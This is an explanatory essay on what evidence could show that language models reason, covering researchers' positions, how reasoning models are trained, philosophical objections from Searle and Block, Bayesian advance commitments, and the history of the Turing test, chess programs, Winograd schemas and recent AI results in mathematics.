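# What would count as evidence that machines reason: tests that skeptics and proponents could both accept

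## What the two sides disagree about and what a shared test needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Since 2024, developers have trained some of these programs further to write out long stretches of working before they answer, and they call the resulting programs reasoning models. Reasoning models now solve problems in mathematics and programming that most people can't, including at least one famous problem that specialists had failed to solve. Researchers who agree on these results disagree about whether the models achieve them by reasoning. In this dispute, a skeptic doubts that current AI systems reason, and a proponent holds that they do. Neither word implies a view on whether the systems are useful or safe.

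### Where the disputants stood in July 2026

Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* collects the positions of several well-known researchers. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, says that extra training makes models more accurate on reasoning tasks than plain language models. She adds that the text these models write on the way to an answer does not necessarily match what goes on inside them, and that much of it is useless and can be removed.

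Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, whose background is in planning algorithms, does not dispute the results either ("We are in wondrous times," he said), but he disputes the explanation. His working hypothesis is that the models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which is closer to pattern matching (answering by resemblance to examples) than to reasoning, but lies between the two. On this account, writing out intermediate steps gives the model material that makes a good answer more likely, much as a person might mumble half-related words to jog a memory.

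Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, holds the opposite view. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he said of the proof an OpenAI model had produced that May, which settled the unit distance problem, an open question in mathematics. He added that anyone could check, because OpenAI had released the model's working. But OpenAI had released only a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model, and the company has not shown the raw text of its reasoning models since 2024. A tidied summary can show that an argument is sound, but not that the model used it to reach the answer.

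The two sides agree on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings, especially those on small open models, may not hold for the newest commercial models. None of them denied that the models produce significant, accurate results.

### How developers make a reasoning model

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and train a neural network on enormous quantities of it. They adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it predicts the next token well. The trained network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question of who first walked on the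 Moon. The paper says the user is in effect asking which words most probably follow such a phrase in the training text, and that those words are "Neil Armstrong".

In 2022 researchers found that a language model does better on simple logic and arithmetic if the prompt includes worked examples, or just the instruction to think step by step. The text the model then writes before its answer is called a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are trained to write this text without the examples or the instruction.

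Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) explain this training in *Position*, using the model DeepSeek R1 as an example. The developers collect many problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model generates several attempts, each consisting of intermediate text followed by a marked-off answer. The program checks only the answer. The developers then update the model's parameters to make sequences that ended in a correct answer more likely and the others less likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method does not reward the intermediate text for being true or for leading to the answer.

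Both sides can accept that description. If training rewards correct answers, sound steps may be the most dependable way to reach them, and training would then favor those steps. But it would also favor any text that happens to make a correct answer more likely. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he thought the chances were "not very high" that such training encourages models to write faithful chains of thought, meaning chains that reflect the computation behind the answer.

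Developers call a system a "reasoning model" because of how they trained it, so the name doesn't establish how the system works. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about such names in 1976. He wrote that a programmer who labels the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and then see whether they can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

### Three uses of one word

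The two sides disagree partly about what "reasoning" means. Some people mean that a system correctly solves problems that take several steps. Others mean that it applies a procedure that also works on new cases. Still others mean that it produces its answers through internal steps, each inferred from the one before.

Proponents tend to rest their case on correct answers. *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, defines reasoning broadly as drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations. Its author grants that looking like reasoning doesn't make a chain of thought evidence of it, since a trivial program could print similar strings. The author's evidence is that models use these chains to solve real tasks. On this view, human reasoning inspired machine reasoning as flapping wings inspired aircraft, and nobody should expect the two to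 look alike. Bubeck's remark about reasoning "like a human would" claims more than this, but elsewhere in the same interview he too said that it was more productive to discuss what the models can do. Proponents also don't have to believe that models carry out logical deductions internally. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes the proponents' side in its title, yet considers it implausible that, for many of the successes so far, the written steps express a matching process of deduction inside the model.

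Mitchell asks for a procedure that works on new problems. In her GPT-4-era essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, she described reasoning as an umbrella term for deduction, induction, analogy, common sense and other systematic methods, and added that people usually think it requires abstraction. Someone who can reason about addition can add any two numbers, and after learning about number bases can quickly learn to add in any base. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not".

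*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) turns this demand into two quantities, ε and δ. If a text *x* is reworded without changing its logic, the model's probabilities for the next token should barely change. The largest shift allowed is ε, measured as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If *y* follows from *x* by a rule of inference, the model should give *y* a probability of at least 1 − δ, even when the wording changes. Both quantities would be zero for a flawless reasoner and larger for real models and real people, and the two sides could then argue about how large.

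Kambhampati and Floridi are more concerned with whether the intermediate steps contribute to the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the prompt and the intermediate text together lead to the solution in some logical way, which experimenters can approach by corrupting or deleting the steps. They write that their main argument is not about whether the text is human-like, which they consider hard to pin down. Floridi and colleagues answer the question on general grounds. They argue that when the instruction to think step by step improves a model's accuracy, the model has switched to a style of output that tends to accompany correct solutions in the training text, and has not started to deduce.

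An old experiment with multiplication shows that a model can meet the standard for reasoning in one of these uses and fail it in the others. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes how Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues gave GPT-3 further training on almost all products of up to four digits by two, and step-by-step instructions for those of up to three digits by two. They held back a fifth of the problems for testing. The model was nearly perfect on problems it had seen in training but did poorly on new ones. The team also checked single-digit products, carries and sums separately, and found that these could be completely wrong even when the final answer was right. The model would have passed a test that required only correct answers to familiar problems, but failed one that required the procedure to carry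 over to new problems or the steps to produce the answer. GPT-3 is long obsolete and the result is weak evidence about models of 2026, but a system that behaved the same way today would get the same conflicting verdicts.

A pocket calculator gives correct answers, its procedure works for any numbers that fit on the display, and its internal steps produce those answers, yet hardly anyone says that it reasons. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke excludes it by distinguishing computation, which follows a set algorithm, from reasoning, which requires choosing between approaches and being able to abandon a bad one. By that standard, long multiplication is a poor test of reasoning for people and machines alike. His main complaint is that skeptical papers measure models against an ideal reasoner who does not exist. People also rely on templates, bring in irrelevant details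 and give up on hard problems, and philosophers have no agreed definition of ideal reasoning. The complaint is fair against a paper that only reports a model's errors, but it has less force against one that also gives people the same task under the same conditions to set a baseline.

### Positions that no test of behavior could move

Two philosophical arguments from the early 1980s, if correct, would make such tests irrelevant. Both are objections to the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

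In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, a language he does not know. He follows English rules for matching the symbols he receives with symbols to hand back, going by their shapes alone. To the people outside, the symbols they pass in are questions and the ones he returns are answers, and the rules are so good that his answers match a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

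The most common objection to Searle's Chinese Room argument is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including its rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that insisting the system must understand because it passes the Turing Test assumes what is in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the aim as a proof that digital computers cannot understand language or think, "now or in the future", so someone convinced by the argument has no reason to consult future test scores.

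Searle's argument is about understanding, however, and much of the present dispute remains even if he is right. The man's rulebook might work for questions its writers never thought of, or it might contain only stock replies, and finding out which takes an experiment. Searle would deny that the symbols mean anything to the man in either case.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) raises a different objection, that a machine could converse sensibly without being intelligent. Two people can type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Suppose programmers list all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, and store the list in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with those three sentences, and so on until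 the hour ends. Every response is sensible, yet according to Block the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and whose brilliant-looking chess is therefore no evidence of his own ability.

Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, but not that it must be produced the way it is in people. He says that Martians whose minds worked on quite different principles could be fully intelligent, and that denying this would be chauvinism. In his view, only certain processes, such as looking up stored replies, disqualify a system. Skeptics who point out that language models compute differently from brains can therefore use Block's argument only if they show that the difference is a disqualifying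 one.

Block himself estimated that such a machine would need some 10<sup>1500</sup> stored strings for an hour's conversation, far more than there are particles in the universe. But he argued that the machine need only be logically possible, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, thinks that the physics does matter, and calculates how long the machine could last. Speech carries about 17 bits of information a second (200 words a minute, at five bits a word), so each further second multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. Shieber allows the machine a store as big as the universe with one bit in every Planck volume, a space about 10<sup>−35</sup> meters across, which he calls a gross overestimate of what is possible.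 Even that store would run out after some 37 seconds, and multiplying the radius of the universe by ten would add only 0.6 of a second. Once he counts the time that signals need to cross the store, the limit drops to about 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius with a realistic storage density would last about six.

Block's table is a valid objection to defining intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, even if nobody could build it, but it gives no good reason to doubt an actual machine that has just talked sensibly for an hour, because that machine is not looking up whole conversations. The pure table is only the crudest alternative to reasoning, however. Block also suggested a hybrid with fewer stored conversations and a bag of tricks, and Kambhampati's approximate retrieval is a similar mechanism. Shieber's arithmetic does not exclude either. To exclude them, a test would have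 to identify something the mechanism could not do with the resources it has, as his calculation does for the table.

Højer's shorter argument also leads to a position that no test result could change. Højer points out that a language model with a limited context is formally a Markov process, because the probabilities for the next token depend only on the text currently in view. Good scores on ε and δ would therefore show only that this process is stable, and "inference", in the statistician's sense, would be a better word than "reasoning". The formal point is correct, but the description fits systems that do inferential work as well as those that don't. Any computer with finite memory moves from state to state in a way that depends only on its current state, including one running a theorem prover, which follows explicit rules of logic.

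### What a pass is worth

People whose minds a result could change still need to make an advance commitment, which is a dated statement, published before the result is known, of what a given outcome would show. Without one, a skeptic can object after a pass that the test was too easy, and a proponent can object after a failure that it was unfair. These objections are hard to dismiss because either may be correct.

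The two sides can use probability theory to write the commitment down. The Bayes factor of a result is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival hypothesis. Multiplying the prior odds of the first hypothesis by the Bayes factor gives the updated odds. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a system reasons, and a proponent thinks there is an 80% chance. They agree on a test and agree that a system that reasons would have a 90% chance of passing it. But the skeptic thinks a system that does not reason would have a 50% chance of passing, and the proponent thinks it would have a 10% chance.

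When the system passes, the skeptic's Bayes factor is 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. The proponent's Bayes factor is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into odds of 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

| | Belief before | Chance that a non-reasoner passes | Bayes factor of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
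|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 10% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% | 2% |
| Proponent | 80% | 0.1 | 9 | 97% | 31% |
| Skeptic who had agreed to 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 | 9 | 50% | 1% |

Both sides have followed the rules, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 70 percentage points to about 80. If the skeptic had agreed to the 0.1 figure beforehand, the same pass would have raised the skeptic's estimate to 50%, and a second pass on an independent test of the same quality would have raised it to 90%. When each pass multiplies the skeptic's odds by only 1.8, reaching 90% takes eight passes.

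The two sides first have to agree on how well a non-reasoner would do on the test, which is a bigger obstacle than their different starting opinions. For Searle and Block, a non-reasoner is as likely to pass as a reasoner, so the Bayes factor is 1 and a pass should not change anyone's belief. At the other extreme, someone who takes reasoning to mean only giving correct answers thinks a non-reasoner could hardly pass, so for that person a pass nearly settles the matter.

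The skeptic's 0.5 should have a basis, and it usually does. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 lecture, lists ways a model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. The test problems may have been in its training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may piece together an answer from similar problems, or the problems may contain accidental clues. Mitchell wants experimenters to treat each possibility as a hypothesis and design a control for it, as psychologists do with infants and animals.

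Her model is the case of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A board of inquiry declared his abilities genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer, and with the questioner's face hidden, and Hans failed. He had been reading faces to see when to stop. A horse that could read faces but not count would pass the ordinary demonstrations nearly every time, so passing them was almost no evidence of counting. When the questioner did not know the answer, the same horse could pass only by luck. Pfungst had changed the test so that believers and doubters could agree that a horse that could not count was unlikely to pass. If a skeptic of machine reasoning names the suspected shortcut in advance, the test can be changed in the same way to block it.

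Proponents also have to defend a number, the probability that a reasoner would pass the test. In 2025, Apple researchers reported that reasoning models collapsed on scaled-up puzzles. *The rise of reasoning machines* objects that the models could not print enough text to give the full solution to one of the puzzles, and that individual failures cannot prove the absence of a trait. That position is coherent, but a proponent who holds it should say before the test that even a reasoner would pass only, for instance, three times in ten. A failure then lowers the proponent's confidence that the model reasons from 80% to just 76%, but a pass is also weaker evidence, with a Bayes factor of 3 instead of 9.

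## The historical record of tests set, passed and disowned

Researchers began proposing tests of machine thought in 1950, long before anyone had built a machine that might pass one. Machines have since passed several of these tests, so we can compare what people said a pass would show with what they said afterward.

### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He thought it absurd to answer the question from the ordinary use of its words, because that would amount to an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that became standard, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a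 person.

Turing answered nine objections in advance, including arguments from theology, mathematical logic and consciousness, and Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Another objection was that no machine would ever do certain things, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing observed that describing a method by which a machine could do such a thing rarely impresses anyone, because people think any mechanical method must be "really rather base". He also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. His friend Robin Gandy later said the paper was meant more as propaganda than as philosophy.

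Turing also predicted in the paper that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Some organizers of later contests treated this as a pass mark, so that a program could pass by fooling 30% of the judges. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at an event in London by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and ignorance. The organizers announced that it had passed the Turing test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the program as "clearly non-intelligent".

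Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a much stricter version. They recruited 126 students and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance. A machine would pass unless interrogators judged it to be the human significantly less than half the time. Since inattentive interrogators guessing at random would also produce a pass, the experiment included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that attentive interrogators should recognize as a machine.

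Some of the language models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona to play, an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

| Machine | Chosen as the human by students | By Prolific workers | Overall |
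|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona did more than pass. Interrogators chose it over the real person significantly more often than chance. The result is solid but is weak evidence about reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were unusually likely to be right when they based a verdict on a witness's lack of knowledge, so a machine that displayed its full abilities would have been identified. Jones and Bergen had defined a pass in advance, but nobody had settled what passing would show about intelligence. They conclude that the test is fundamentally one of humanlikeness.

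The ELIZA results are also a reason to distrust the older claims of success. With Prolific workers as interrogators, a program from the 1960s came within three percentage points of the 30% mark, even though it had to beat a real person each time. A longer interrogation, like the one specified in a 2002 bet between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil, would at least leave more time for hard questions.

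### Chess

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, told an audience that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". He forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell published the forecasts in 1958. In a paper on chess that year with J. C. Shaw, they wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

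*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reports that a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's own chess program in 35 moves in October 1960. According to Dreyfus, the three men said nothing about their program's poor games, and Simon's next publication on chess announced a program for "highly creative" endgames. Enthusiasts were also too quick to credit machines with new mathematics. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for a proof about isosceles triangles that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that Pappus had given the same proof in about 300 AD.

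Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher writing for the RAND Corporation, thought these failures had a common cause. He divided intelligent activities into four areas and placed chess among the formal systems too large to search exhaustively, where he expected computers to succeed "to only a small extent". He argued that a chess player makes the idea of danger only as precise as the position requires, while a program has to define danger in advance. A crude definition leads to crude play, and one that takes every consequence into account becomes circular. He wrote that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess" and hoped the field would meet in November 1967 to measure its vision against reality.

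Earlier that year, Dreyfus himself played Mac Hack VI, a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. He lost in 37 moves, according to the game record in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. Simon called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that one program had lost to a ten-year-old, but in popular retellings such as *MacHack Attack* he had claimed that no program could beat a ten-year-old. The game showed that his account of the state of the art was out of date, but it hardly tested his argument about the limits of computers, because he was a weak player. He called himself a "rank amateur", and the chess coach who wrote *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) thought even that was too generous.

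In a reply that the website Daily Papert reproduces as *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert of MIT objected that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could.

The decisive test came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years after Simon's deadline. It won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, an approach Dreyfus had expected to fail. On American television after the match, Dreyfus said everybody had known computers would eventually win at chess, because the game is cut off from the rest of life and a fast enough machine can work through its possibilities. He had indeed described chess in 1965 as independent of outside context and calculable in principle, but he had also argued, wrongly, that computers would not get far with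 it in practice.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would do more than play chess. It would have general intelligence, and might reply to an invitation to play that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought" but now realized that it didn't.

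He had come to think less of chess as a test, but he did not change his opinion of machines until 2023, after he had seen what large language models could do. In an interview that year, he said it was traumatic to watch some of his core beliefs collapse, including the belief that machines were very far from human thought.

Other observers made a similar distinction in 1997. An essay in the Washington Examiner's archive called Deep Blue's method brute force and said it was "not artificial intelligence", a term the essay kept for programs that emulate human thinking. Kasparov, by contrast, mistook one move for a sign of humanlike intelligence. According to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, one of Deep Blue's engineers revealed much later that the program had chosen that move at random after failing to settle on a best one.

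### The AI effect and wishful names

The AI historian Pamela McCorduck described the skeptics' side of this pattern in *Machines Who Think* (1979). Each time a computer did something that had seemed to require thought, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking after all. Researchers now call this the AI effect. Turing had predicted it in his comment about "base" methods.

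The phrase is usually an accusation, but the pattern can be innocent. A critic who disowns a test after a machine passes it may be protecting a conclusion, or may have learned from the machine that the task requires less than everyone supposed. Hofstadter's remark about chess fits McCorduck's description exactly, but he was right about Deep Blue, which could not have discussed poetry.

Proponents have the reverse habit of crediting a machine with an ability before anyone has shown it. Drew McDermott, whose 1976 advice to rename a program's UNDERSTAND loop G0034 came up earlier, called such labels "wishful mnemonics". He wrote, in a passage quoted by Quanta Magazine, that a researcher who uses one "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. He thought a duller name describing its search method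 would have prevented a lot of needless excitement. By 1965, Dreyfus could credit the program with solving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle and others of similar difficulty, which was far less than its name suggested.

### The box in the pen

In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation since the early 1950s, argued that high-quality translation without human help was not feasible. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) bases this argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a short story about Little John, who looks for his toy box and is happy when he finds it. A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

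His colleagues suggested giving the computer the missing knowledge. He dismissed this as a demand for a universal encyclopedia, which he considered "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know an unlimited number of facts because they infer new ones as they need them. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences in the same circumstances as a person. Macklovitch (1995) points out that the sentence requires reasoning about sizes as well as knowledge of them.

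The sentence was tested on people before the argument reached print. Ellis (1959), in *Human Translateability Test*, read it to eight people without the story, and they found it puzzling or nonsensical. When they heard the whole paragraph, all eight took the pen to be a playpen, but in discussion they said that without a clearer context it could be a pigpen. Ellis and the eight agreed that the paragraph was not a fair test. No machine had attempted it yet, so they could not be accused of excusing a result.

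Bar-Hillel's position varied. Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that accurate automatic translation would need storage for trillions of bits, programs that improved by learning, or a combination of the two. This fairly describes the systems that eventually succeeded. Nirenburg (1995) quotes another passage in which Bar-Hillel limited his doubts to "present day machines" and allowed that the situation might soon change. Yet Bar-Hillel (1962) said that fully automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators. He died in 1975, so nobody knows what he would have said about a program that translated his sentence correctly.

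In *The Box is in the Pen*, He, Wang and colleagues (2020) turned the single sentence into a test suite for common sense in translation. In *Machine Translation*, Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024) consider Dreyfus's similar argument that translation requires a human grasp of context. They conclude that the performance of language models calls that argument into question, at least for someone who judges by behavior alone.

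Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has kept a list of simple sentences that translation programs get wrong. He started in 2016 with Google Translate, then turned to its rival DeepL and later to ChatGPT. *Google Translate fails on simple sentences* reports that a little experimentation usually turned up a variant that broke the programs, but that their ability to connect distant words was getting impressive. Davis never offered the list as a criterion for anything, so updating it did not move a goalpost. *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2023) warns readers that the list should "under no circumstances" be taken for a serious benchmark.

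### The Winograd schemas

Davis also helped build a test that he did offer as a criterion. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test, and he, Davis and Leora Morgenstern published a fuller version in 2012. They named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase.

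The pairing blocks many shortcuts, such as always picking the nearer noun, which gives the right answer for one sentence of each pair and the wrong answer for the other. The rules also excluded pairs that a program could solve from word meanings alone, such as one about women who stop taking pills because "they were pregnant" or because "they were carcinogenic". They excluded pairs that a program could solve from common word associations too, such as one about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it was going so fast". A program that guessed would score 50%, while people score about 95%.

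Kocijan and colleagues explain that the designers believed a system that solved Winograd schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense and could act intelligently in the sense Turing had in mind. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, still defined a schema as requiring commonsense or world knowledge. That year six programs entered the only competition ever held. It used a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts, and the best program scored 58%.

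Three years later, language models trained on large amounts of text and then on similar problems had nearly closed the gap. Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another group reached 90.1% in November.

Several people had warned the designers. Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract "clever tricks" and would be solved "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether success alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. In 2013, Charles Ortiz and others suggested that systems should also have to explain their choices.

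In their 2022 paper with Kocijan and others, Davis and Morgenstern concede that Hofstadter, Boutilier and Ortiz were right. They say that the test was natural for people and easy to score but did not adequately measure common sense, and that it was a mistake to assume that machines must solve a problem the way people do. They had not required explanations because nobody knew how to grade them, and they add that if the test had required explanations, they would probably now be writing about the difficulties with that requirement. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reaches the same conclusion and compares the schemas to the Turing test, which also has weaknesses that a program can exploit without humanlike intelligence.

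### Telling correction from goalpost-moving

Writers return to these cases because they make good stories, so the cases don't show how often people disown a test after a machine passes it. An estimate would also have to include the tests whose designers accepted the result, which are easier to forget.

The cases suggest that someone who rejects a test after a machine has passed it is correcting a mistake if they can show the flaw without relying on the pass, and moving the goalposts if they can't. One way to check is to ask whether the same objection would have counted against the test if the machine had failed. The objection that some of the questions give away the answer would have, but the objection that the test can't require thought because a machine passed it would not, since it depends on the pass.

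By this rule, skeptics were entitled to drop chess as a test of general intelligence. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his chess program Belle against one another, each searching to a different depth, and every extra step of depth made the program markedly stronger. This was evidence, well before Deep Blue, that more search could substitute for more insight. Dreyfus had also noted in 1965 that chess is isolated from everything else people do.

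A skeptic who had said that chess required general intelligence, or that computers could not play it well, should have retracted the claim. Hofstadter did, but Dreyfus instead said that everyone had known. Even Kocijan and colleagues oversimplify the history when they write that nobody believed chess was essential to building an intelligent agent. Hofstadter's 1979 prediction implied that a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess, and Newell, Shaw and Simon had placed chess at the core of the intellect.

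Deep Blue's engineers could explain how it worked, so nobody had to guess that it was searching. The engineers who build language models can't settle the question in the same way. Wright (2026) reports in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won* that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called AI's progress in his field "a Deep Blue-Kasparov moment". His comparison was about who wins. A skeptic who extends it to the method, and claims that a language model only matches patterns as Deep Blue only searched, still has to provide evidence for that claim.

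The schemas are a more mixed case. In 2018, before any system did well, researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection violated the designers' requirement that simple associations not give away the answer. That flaw meets the rule, but it explains little of the eventual score. A program that solved those 37 sentences and guessed at the rest would average 57%. To reach 90%, it would also have to get about 89% of the other sentences right.

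Stronger evidence came in 2021, when Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the scoring, the training and the form of the task to close several loopholes, and existing models scored significantly lower. They published after models had passed the test, but their objection doesn't depend on that result, because lax scoring and leaked answers would spoil the test for any system. Kocijan and colleagues also point out that language models still made nonsensical errors elsewhere. Such errors can show that a model can score high on the schemas without having general common sense, but a skeptic who relies on them has to concede something if later models stop making them.

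## Achievements in mathematics

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 2026 language models did so several times, on problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Mathematics suits a shared test because a proof's validity does not depend on who or what wrote it. Open problems are especially suitable because they have no published solution for a model to repeat.

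### Four results and how people checked them

Students at the International Mathematical Olympiad get nine hours over two days to solve six new problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a reasoning model had solved five of the six within the same time limit, enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's proofs, and former medalists marked OpenAI's. Quanta Magazine quotes a 2025 remark by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, and Ernest Davis, who helped build the Winograd schemas, that even very successful mathematicians may list such a medal on their CVs for life. Years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on the risks of AI, had bet on AI winning such a medal, but they disagreed about the speed of progress, not reasoning.

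Olympiad problems are new each year, but their authors know the solutions, and contestants prepare with large collections of similar older problems. A skeptic can therefore attribute a medal to the new problems' resemblance to old ones, though that explanation is harder to apply to research.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n* itself. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved the conjecture, in one shot according to Quanta Magazine. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the prospect would have seemed laughable even "a month ago".

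On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science.

OpenAI released the proof both as a manuscript in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and lists the Navier–Stokes result among the theorems that have one. However, *A claimed proof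 of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so the Lean check verifies the theorem but not the written argument.

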